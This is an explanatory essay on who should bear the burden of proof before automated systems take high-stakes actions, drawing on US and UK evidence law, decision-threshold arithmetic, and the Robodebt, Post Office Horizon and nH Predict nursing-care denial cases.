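# Burden of proof in high-consequence AI decisions: who must show that an action is justified before it is carried out

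## What it means to bear the burden of proof for an action

The burden of proof is the duty to show that a claim holds, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, where one side asserts something about the past and the other denies it. The same duty arises whenever someone must justify a serious action that would affect another person. Automated systems now propose many such actions when they recommend drugs, release payments, refuse insurance claims and change the software that runs a business. No single body of law settles whether someone must show that such an action is justified or that it is unjustified.

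Suppose an AI system is about to prescribe a blood-pressure drug (a programme in Utah puts a system in roughly this position for renewals). The patient's last kidney test is two years old, and her record doesn't say whether she takes anything that would interact with the drug. The drug may well be right for her, but nobody can show that it is. Given this record, one rule would withhold the prescription until someone produces the evidence, and she may then go without a drug she needs. Given the same record, the opposite rule would issue the prescription unless someone produces evidence against it, and she may then take a drug that harms her.

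### Production and persuasion

In American courts, "burden of proof" can mean either the burden of persuasion or the burden of production. *Schaffer v. Weast*, a US Supreme Court decision about special education (O'Connor, 2005), defines the burden of persuasion by which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence at a given point in the proceedings. A party can meet its burden of production by giving the judge evidence to consider and still fail to persuade.

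In Schaffer v. Weast, the same judge ruled for different sides depending on who bore the burden of persuasion. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the school district's plan for his learning disabilities was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and sought compensation for the cost. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents. Justice O'Connor remarked that very few cases would be so evenly balanced. That is plausible for a hearing in which both sides call witnesses, but less so for an automated action, where the evidence may be only what a database happened to contain.

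O'Connor started from the ordinary rule that the person who seeks to change the present state of affairs bears the risk of failing to prove the case. The US Department of Labor used to apply a different rule, known as "true doubt", to claims such as those of miners with black lung disease. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the claimant won. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), in an earlier opinion by O'Connor, because it conflicted with the *Administrative Procedure Act*. The Act places the burden of proof on the proponent of a rule or order unless another statute provides otherwise.

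Courts also recognise an exception for facts that only the opponent is in a position to know. The Schaffers relied on it, and O'Connor called it their most plausible argument. It failed because Congress had already reduced the schools' advantage in information by letting parents inspect the school's records, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that policy, convenience and fairness can justify a different allocation. The majority's reasoning depends heavily on those parental rights, and a patient who wants to contest what a prescribing system did has no comparable rights unless some law grants them.

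### How a burden shifts during a dispute

A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as true until someone brings evidence against it. The unanimous Supreme Court decision in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) illustrates the effect. The department, a state agency, had passed Burdine over for a supervisor's post and then dismissed her, while keeping a man as the only professional employee in her division. She sued for sex discrimination.

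Burdine bore the burden of persuasion throughout. She first had to prove a fairly simple set of facts, namely that she was qualified for an available position and that the agency had rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. This proof raised a presumption that the agency had discriminated, and the burden of production passed to the agency. It had to put a lawful reason into evidence, clearly and with reasonable specificity; a lawyer's argument was not enough. The agency did not have to persuade the court that this was its real reason. Once it had produced the reason, the presumption no longer applied, and Burdine had to convince the court that the reason was a pretext. Her original evidence still counted, but it no longer compelled a finding in her favour.

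The lower court wanted the employer to prove its reason, because an employer who only has to state a reason can make one up. Powell answered that the reason must be specific enough for the plaintiff to attack, that employers have an incentive to support it anyway, and that the plaintiff can demand documents and see the federal investigators' file. These are decent answers for a dispute between people, but the lower court's worry is stronger when software can easily generate a fluent reason for any output on request, since that reason may have little to do with how the system reached the result.

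Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption in a federal civil case shifts the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The word "presumed" in a law about automated decisions may therefore not shift the burden of persuasion. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, one adequate explanation can defeat it.

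### How strong the evidence must be

The standard of proof is separate from the question of who bears the burden. Burger (1979) wrote in *Addington v. Texas* that a standard allocates the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary claim for money, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence (in Britain, the balance of probabilities), which means more likely than not, and the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and so bears almost all the risk. The "clear and convincing" standard lies between these two and applies in matters such as fraud and deportation.

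Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard, because a person should not share the risk of error equally when his possible injury is much greater than any possible harm to the state. Chief Justice Burger acknowledged that no one had studied how jurors understand the three standards of proof (preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, and beyond a reasonable doubt), and that the middle one was probably the hardest to grasp.

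Unequal stakes do not automatically raise the standard of proof, though. In the Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had the burden of proving that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay requirements. The workers argued for a standard of clear and convincing evidence, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court unanimously kept the default standard, a preponderance of the evidence. It departs from that default only where a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases of coercive government action such as taking away citizenship. Most automated decisions by private companies would fall under the default if they came before a US civil court, even if one side had far more access to the records.

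### From past events to an action not yet taken

Addington's case depended partly on whether he would be dangerous in future, whereas a criminal court decides whether the accused did something. Burger observed that the reasonable-doubt standard works when applied to "specific, knowable facts", and he doubted that a state could ever prove to that standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. A proposed prescription presents the same difficulty. Before the patient takes the drug, a doctor can establish only the probability that it will help her and the present facts on which that probability rests.

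Who bears the burden also depends on timing. Before an action, the person proposing it wants a change, so the ordinary rule places the burden on them. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, for example, the applicant or the proponent of an order bears the burden unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. After harm, the injured person is the one seeking a remedy in court, so the burden falls on them. Suppose an AI system chose a drug for a patient and nobody recorded why. An approver who requires justification in advance would block the prescription, protecting the patient if the drug was a bad choice. But if the drug has already injured her, the missing record may defeat her claim.

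According to the notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a criminal court with too little evidence can simply punish nobody, but in a civil claim for injury, somebody has already lost money. A court that finds the claim unproven and refuses compensation is therefore deciding that the injured person should bear the cost alone.

The ordinary rule is harder to apply to continuing actions because more than one thing can count as the change. If the patient has taken her drug for ten years, the change could accurately be described as either the renewal or the interruption that would follow a refusal. Whoever writes the default (what happens when nobody meets the burden) has to choose between these descriptions, and that choice can matter more than the standard of proof.

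The evidence comes in two kinds. System-level justification is evidence that a system is good enough for a class of actions. For example, doctors in a trial might review several hundred of a system's prescription renewals and find no serious error. Developers of driverless vehicles assemble this kind of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Action-level justification is evidence that a particular action is warranted now. For a single renewal, it could include a recent kidney test and a current list of the patient's other drugs.

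Evidence that a system is generally reliable can't replace evidence that a particular action is justified, or vice versa. A system that is right 99 times in 100 may be little better than a guess for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, and an untested system may propose something that any doctor would immediately confirm. But evidence for a particular action always depends on evidence about groups. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm an individual patient, so the decision has to rest on data from trials. The patient's own facts determine which group's data apply to her, so a good average isn't enough without checking that she resembles the people it came from.

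### Who can bear the burden

Five parties could bear the burden of proof for the prescription: the system, the developer that built it, the operator that put it to use (such as a clinic or a pharmacy chain), the approver whose consent the prescription needs, and the affected person, here the patient. They hold different evidence. The developer knows how it trained and tested the system. The operator knows which patients the system is used for and what has gone wrong since it was introduced. The approver can examine the individual case, given time and access to the record. The patient knows her symptoms and which medicines she actually takes, but she usually knows nothing about the software.

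The system can supply a good deal of evidence, including the data it used, the rule it applied, a log of each step and an estimate of its own confidence. But it cannot bear the burden of proof, because bearing it means losing something when the proof fails. A prescribing system has no money to compensate the patient and no licence for a medical board to withdraw, so if its proposal turns out to be unsupported, the loss falls on one of the other four. Its confidence score is also not independent evidence for the proposal, because the same computation produces both and a fault in it can corrupt both. Someone else has to show that prescriptions scored at 0.99 are correct 99 times in 100.

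Sometimes it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden for claims about the system, and for the operator or approver to bear it for claims about a particular action, because they have the relevant evidence. Where a law doesn't assign the burden, it tends to fall on whoever has to complain, generally the affected person.

### When the evidence is strong enough to act

How probable must it be that the action is right before someone carries it out? Decision theory gives an answer in one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *H* the loss from acting wrongly, and *B* the loss from failing to act when action was right. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *pB*. Acting is better when

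(1 − *p*)*H* < *pB*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

A drug that could gravely harm the wrong patient and would slightly benefit the right one might have *H* = 99 and *B* = 1, which gives a threshold of 99/100, or 0.99. Even at *p* = 0.95, the expected loss is 4.95 from prescribing and 0.95 from holding back. In an emergency where the treatment has modest risks and delay is dangerous, *H* might be 10 and *B* 40, which gives a threshold of 10/50, or 0.2. At *p* = 0.3, the expected loss is 7 from treating and 12 from waiting, so it is right to treat even though the treatment is probably unnecessary.

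The formula also gives the default when the evidence is evenly balanced and *p* is 0.5. In the first example, this is far below the threshold, so no action should be taken, but in the second it is well above the threshold and justifies the treatment. An emergency may therefore reverse the default, so that anyone who wants to withhold the treatment has to show that *p* is below 0.2. When *H* and *B* are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the civil standard.

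This result is old in both law and medicine. John Kaplan applied it to verdicts in 1968, and Koppl (2018), in the *Seton Hall Law Review*, restates his rule, according to which a jury should convict if and only if the expected harms of acquittal exceed the expected benefits. On this view, a jury that thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied the method to medical treatment and added the option of gathering more information, which courts mostly lack. It derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between. The patient with the two-year-old kidney result probably belongs in the middle range, so a system that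 can only issue or refuse a prescription cannot handle her properly.

The formula works only if *H* and *B* are net quantities and the losses are independent of *p*. In the version Djulbegovic and colleagues set out, *B* is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, including side effects, and *H* is the difference it makes to a patient who does not have it. If the definition of the disease already includes the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent, as with a recurring blood clot, the calculation counts that outcome twice.

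The threshold also depends on someone's values. Suppose that a treatment halves a 20% risk of serious illness among patients who have the disease, and seriously harms 2% of everyone who takes it. For a patient who considers the side effect and the illness equally bad, *H* is 2, *B* is 10 − 2 = 8, and the threshold is 0.2. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the illness, *H* is 4, *B* is 6, and the threshold is 0.4. If the probability of disease is 0.3, the prescription is justified only for the first patient. An operator that fixes a single threshold in software makes this value judgment for all its patients, perhaps without noticing.

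The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare record a less technical objection, that a rule which minimises expected loss case by case could recommend convicting someone known to be innocent if the stakes seemed high enough. They also record the point that one has to consider how repeated use of the rule affects the whole system. In software, similarly, a threshold that looks sensible for one prescription may, over a million of them, concentrate the errors on the same small group of patients. The formula adds up losses without accounting for who suffers them, so it can inform the choice of a standard but can't settle it alone.

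### What a clean record proves

Where would a figure such as 0.99 come from? Often from a trial in which nothing went wrong. A run without failures is evidence of a low failure rate, though weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that each of *n* trials fails with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance of no failure at all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the largest *f* that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance equal to 5%:

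(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run without failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

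With 300 faultless renewals, the developer can support a failure rate of at most about 1%, which only just meets the 0.99 threshold. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same 1% then takes about 470 trials.

The assumptions carry most of the weight:

- The trials must be independent. If 300 renewals come from 30 patients with ten each, the effective number may be nearer 30, and the bound nearer 10%.
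- The failure rate must be the same in every trial and the same in use. Three hundred patients with healthy kidneys give no information about patients with kidney disease, and a new version of the software starts again from zero.
- Reviewers must recognise every failure. A harm that appears after six months will not show up in a four-week trial.
- The developer must report every run. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, so a developer that tests twenty such systems has about a 63% chance of at least one perfect record to show.

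Even a sound bound needs care in the threshold formula, because the formula requires a probability and 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit on one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire in later decision calculations. It recommends openly stating what one believed before the trial and then updating it. For example, after 300 clean trials, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect a failure rate of 1/302, about 0.33%, which gives a success probability of 0.9967. If *H* = 199 and *B* = 1, the threshold is 0.995. The updated estimate exceeds it, but the 0.99 implied by the bound does not, so using the bound would deny patients a system worth having.

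That starting belief is open to dispute, and the paper acknowledges that different supposedly neutral ones can lead to conflicting advice. In an adversarial setting, this favours the cruder method, the bound of 3/*n*, because a developer that wants approval has an incentive to start from an optimistic belief, and the approver would then have to argue about the belief as well as the trial. Using the bound avoids that argument, but the approver will sometimes reject a system that would have done more good than harm.

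## Robodebt and the Horizon prosecutions: people made to disprove a computer

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, and its central calculation was a division. Horizon was the accounting software in British post offices. Neither used machine learning, but in both cases officials acted on a computer's output without first showing that it was correct, and left the people affected to disprove it. The Australian government claimed debts with no proper legal basis from about 433,000 people. In Britain, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to help convict more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who run its local branches.

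### How income averaging created debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared two records of what people on benefits had earned. The tax office held the total each employer had reported, usually for a whole year. The department held the income recipients had declared every fortnight. Under the *Social Security Act 1991*, benefits depended on a recipient's actual income in each fortnight, so that help reached people when they were earning little.

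Catherine Holmes, the retired judge who led a royal commission into the scheme, described the procedure in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). It ran as follows:

1. The software compared the employer's total with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain why.
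3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the averaged income was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the software counted an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money back, with a 10% penalty in many cases. It could deduct the debt from her current benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

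Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June, and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia starts in July. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Under simplified rules invented for this example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above A$100. An averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would therefore reduce her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is A$5,850, and the penalty brings it to A$6,435. She owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings between July and December, but she claimed no benefits then, so there is no underpayment to set against the debt.

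The method is accurate only for people whose income stays the same throughout the period. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the department's data for the commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had an income that steady, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

### Old payslips and unanswered letters

Australian officials had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. When the records disagreed, an officer would look for evidence by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, picking those most likely to reveal a large overpayment. Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch itself as the evidence, and it planned to apply this method to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

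The department had in effect given itself a presumption. The employer in the Burdine case could answer a presumption fairly easily because it knew its own reasons, but a welfare recipient had to find payslips that might be five years old. The department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were reluctant to approach a former boss they had fallen out with, or to reveal that they had been on welfare. The department had the legal power to demand payslips and bank statements, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

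The woman in the example also has no payslips for the fortnights she did not work, because nobody issues them. To show that she earned nothing in March, she would need all 13 payslips from the previous July to December, which add up to the full A$26,000. If she has lost two of them, A$4,000 remains unexplained.

Many people never learned that they had anything to explain. The department wrote to addresses on old files and left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make recipients respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's conclusion that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. For the first 866,857 cases, that would be about 520,000 debts.

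A recipient's silence was evidence of a debt only if people who owed money were more likely to stay silent than people who didn't. If 60% of each group failed to reply, perhaps because they had moved house, a silent person was exactly as likely to owe money as before the department wrote. Yet silence was one of the events that turned a mismatch into a debt. In 2018 officials defended averaging to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. They said it was the best available evidence and that they used it only when someone had passed up the opportunity to provide information, but the best available evidence can still be too weak to justify a debt.

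### What the recipients could prove later

A group of recipients sued in November 2019. Australia's federal government admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone, and it settled on the day the trial was due to start. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of about A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. By his account, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 people.

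Justice Murphy also declared such a debt invalid if the department had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income and nothing else to support that assumption. The department could still use averaging if something about the individual justified it, such as a contract showing that her wages never changed. In the invalid cases, it had lacked this action-level justification. Murphy thought it self-evident that the government should have made sure of its legal basis before demanding money, since it had much more information and money than the people it was pursuing.

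Once the harm was done, however, the recipients bore the burden of proof, as claimants ordinarily do. Murphy wrote that proving ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful was very different from showing that they should have known the method was unreliable. In 2021 he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and he recalled the saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy.

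The royal commission then issued 180 notices to produce documents and obtained more than 958,000 from the government, which the recipients could not have done. Holmes found that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. She also criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of expecting people to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier when nobody had warned them to keep records.

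With the new evidence, the recipients added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026, Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a further A$475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone in the original group; Justice Beach noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, most of it in cancelled and refunded debts. The second payment is more than four times the first, and the main change between the two settlements was that the recipients could prove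 more.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how they work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that staff stop recovering a debt while the recipient disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. That would change the default during a dispute, but it wouldn't help people who never open the letter. The recommendations on automation and debt recovery also don't specify how much evidence the department needs before it claims a debt.

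### Horizon and the presumption that a computer works

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999. When the software showed that a branch should hold more money than it actually held, the sub-postmaster had to account for the shortfall. The Post Office often suspected dishonesty and brought private prosecutions, acting as both the alleged victim and the prosecutor.

A few years earlier, the Post Office would have been subject to section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, which made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that the section served no useful purpose. The barrister Mason writes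 in *Evidence from computers* that the Commission expected courts to fall back on an older presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary, and that it took the phrase to include computers. Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* summarises an analysis by the barrister Paul Marshall, in which the change rested on two mistaken beliefs: that most computer errors are apparent to the operator, and that most result from what the operator types in. These beliefs are reasonable for a mechanical instrument, since people can see when a clock has stopped, but an accounting program can count a transaction twice and carry on normally. The Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on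 it.

Formally, the presumption places only a burden of production on the defendant, who must produce some evidence that the computer was not working properly. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But for the sub-postmasters, the burden of production was decisive. They could testify that they hadn't taken the money and that the figures made no sense, but to show that Horizon was at fault they needed records of its faults, which the Post Office did not give them. Evidence to the public inquiry has shown that the Post Office knew of bugs, errors and defects that a sub-postmaster would not have noticed, and that it didn't disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

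Even if Horizon had been as reliable as the Post Office claimed, a shortfall would have been weak evidence of theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 120,000 accounts a year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 12, half of all shortfalls are false, although the software is right 99.99% of the time. Prosecutors look at the accounts with shortfalls, which is where the rare errors are concentrated. A court can't work out what proportion of shortfalls are false from a general presumption that the software is reliable.

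### Proving a negative

A sub-postmaster who denies that money is missing and a welfare recipient who denies that she earned anything in March both have to prove a negative. Whether they can depends on the records. A complete set of payslips proves that there was no other income from that employer, and a complete log of Horizon's transactions and faults might prove that no cash had disappeared. When they can't, it is usually because the records are lost or the opponent holds them.

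Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Patents provide a standard example. The owner of a patented manufacturing process suspects that a rival is using it but cannot see inside the rival's factory. The law can presume that the rival uses the process unless the rival shows otherwise, or it can give the patent owner access to the rival's records. Moving the burden works even if the records no longer exist, because the party that should have kept them then loses. Access keeps the burden where it was, but it helps only if the records are adequate and the other side hands them over. (Colorado's 2026 rules take the first approach when they presume, against the operator, that a score someone saw counted in the decision.)

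For the sub-postmasters, neither remedy came in time. In 2019 the High Court found Horizon unreliable in *Bates*, a civil case that a group of them had brought against the Post Office. The Court of Appeal quashed a first large group of convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest through the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*. A court hearing an ordinary appeal considers whether each conviction is unsafe. The Act skipped that step for a whole class of cases, so it may also have cleared some guilty people. Parliament accepted that risk to spare hundreds of people, many of them old or ill, from going through the courts again.

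People convicted with the help of Capture, an earlier accounting program, still have to take the slower route. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing their appeals in June 2026. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, argued that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence of guilt. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the government's advisory board on Horizon compensation, replied that the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice had found a clear case that the convictions were unsafe. In his first argument, Railton holds a gap in the record against the people convicted, who probably had no control over what the prosecution kept.

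The Capture prosecutions also complicate the argument for simply restoring section 69. Capture came before Horizon, so section 69 was probably still in force at most of the trials. If the appeals succeed, that will suggest the old rule gave defendants little protection, perhaps because a prosecutor could satisfy it with a witness who had noticed nothing wrong with the computer.

### Whether to keep the presumption

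In January 2025 the British Ministry of Justice opened a twelve-week call for evidence on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 the ministry's web page still described it as closed, and there was no sign of a government response. The presumption therefore appears to remain the law in England and Wales, more than six years after the *Bates* judgment.

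The argument for keeping it is mainly practical. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that computer evidence appears in everything from complex frauds to driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, and text messages are often important in rape cases. If the prosecution had to prove that every phone, server and speed camera was working, trials would take longer, and defendants who had no real doubt about the evidence could use the requirement to cause delay. The Ministry of Justice's press release for the review, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, suggests that a new rule might separate ordinary digital records such as text messages from evidence that software itself generates. That would help a good deal, because a dispute about a text message is usually about who wrote it, whereas Horizon's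 figure for the cash in a branch existed only because the software had calculated it.

The ministry also blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This is true, but the presumption affects who benefits from concealment. When the law presumes that the computer worked, a prosecutor who hides the error records wins by default. If the prosecutor has to produce those records, hiding them means either giving up the computer evidence or lying to the court, which is much riskier than staying silent.

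Hidden faults also occur outside the Post Office. Mason's article begins with a man who bought a fish supper in Girvan, Scotland, but whose bank statement listed a café in Devon, 450 miles away. It also describes a 2009 case in which Mason represented a bank customer who said that £2,100 had been withdrawn from his account at cash machines without his authority. The judge agreed that one should be wary of taking the presumption at face value. Mason had only a page and a half of research on the subject to bring to the case.

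Staged disclosure would avoid the expense of examining every computer system in full at trial. In the first stage, anyone relying on software-generated evidence would hand over a short standard set of documents, such as the list of known faults, the record of recent changes and any audit reports. An organisation that runs its software competently should already have these, and could use the same set in thousands of cases. If the documents showed nothing relevant, the court would accept the software's output. If they showed a fault that could have affected the evidence, or if the organisation couldn't produce them, it would have to prove in the second stage that the output was reliable in that case. Most driving prosecutions would need only the first stage. Horizon prosecutions would probably have reached the second, provided the Post Office had disclosed its list of faults honestly. Because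 the scheme depends on honest disclosure, it needs penalties for concealment and some way for a defendant to pay an expert to read the documents.

Several people have sent reform proposals to the ministry. Alistair Kelman claims in *Recommendations to government* that the one he wrote with James Christie would be self-funding. If it worked as he claims, it would answer much of the objection about cost.

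Machine learning makes the presumption harder to defend. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A facial recognition system can work as its developer intended and still pick out the wrong person. Presuming that it was "operating correctly" is therefore almost no help in judging whether a particular match is right, and a defendant who proves that the match is wrong hasn't shown that the system malfunctioned.

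### The same inversion with AI

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint that has not passed peer review, argues that AI in welfare and policing inverts the burden of proof, so that people have to show that a system harmed them, while vendors rarely have to show that it works fairly and reliably for those it affects. The paper's main example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition match, with no physical evidence connecting him to the scene. Investigators later admitted the mistake and released him. Its welfare example, a single mother whose risk score forces her to prove that she is not a fraudster, is a composite character, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

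The proposed remedy is a ladder with five levels of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own tests and success stories | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations and tests on past cases | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | An independent audit or peer review | How the system behaves inside real institutions |
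| 4 | A monitored field trial that can be reversed | Whether the results hold in other places and at other times |
| 5 | Certification, followed by continuing review | Nothing specified, since the review continues |

The required level rises with the stakes and with how hard the decision is to reverse. A product recommendation needs only Level 1 or 2, while welfare eligibility and police alerts need a Level 4 trial and then Level 5. In response to the objection that this would slow innovation, the paper argues that medicines and aircraft already go through staged testing, that low-stakes tools would escape most of it, and that scandals set a technology back further than audits do. The last point is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it. The cost would fall most heavily on small developers, and the suggested help, such as shared templates and test sets, would only partly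 reduce it.

An audit limited to the arithmetic of Robodebt's software would have found that it divided correctly. A Level 4 trial might have caught the real fault. The department did run pilots, which showed that most people would not respond and that most of the debts would probably be wrong, but it launched the online system across the country in September 2016 without a proper evaluation. The ladder requires a rule on when to stop a trial, but that rule offers little protection if the operator applying it expects to save A$1.7 billion.

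The ladder also deals only with system-level justification. Certifying a facial recognition system at Level 5 would not have supplied the missing evidence against Williams. To get that evidence, the police would have needed to treat the match as a reason to investigate, as Australian officials once treated a mismatch in the tax records. A welfare agency moves the burden to the claimant when it stops her payments because of a risk score and waits for her to object. It has not yet done so if it uses the score only to choose which files an officer reads.

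## Insurance denials: what a doctor's signature proves

One remedy for a scheme like Robodebt is to require a qualified person to approve each decision before it takes effect. American health insurers already have a doctor sign the denial when they decide that a patient no longer needs nursing care and stop paying for it. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, is largely about whether the doctor's signature shows that anyone judged the patient's case.

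The patients have Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. After a hospital stay, the insurer pays for a nursing home only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, so it has to decide repeatedly whether she still qualifies.

### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

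In June 2019 Frances Walter was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She was 85, lived alone and was allergic to pain medicine. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained records of her case. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care, and naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying. According to medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale and she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

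Two days before the denial, a doctor working as a medical director at naviHealth reviewed the case and wrote that Walter had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's criteria, citing the 16.6-day estimate. Walter, who died in December 2022, appealed the denial. In the meantime she used up her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment.

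A staff member enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, including how much trouble she has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and generates a report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

Even an accurate estimate like this can be a bad reason to stop paying. Suppose five earlier patients resembled Walter and needed 8, 11, 14, 20 and 30 days of care. Their average is exactly 16.6 days, yet on day 17 two of the five still need a nursing home. If stopping too early is nine times as bad as paying for unneeded care, the threshold formula requires a probability of 0.9 that the patient is ready to leave, but only three of the five were ready, which gives 0.6. Evidence about Walter herself would have to make up the difference, and that evidence suggested she was not ready.

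The length of earlier stays is also a doubtful measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes for many reasons besides recovery, including running out of money or having poor insurance. If the database includes patients whose insurers cut them off early, their short stays will lower the estimates for later patients. As of 2023, naviHealth had not published a study of how well the tool performed in practice.

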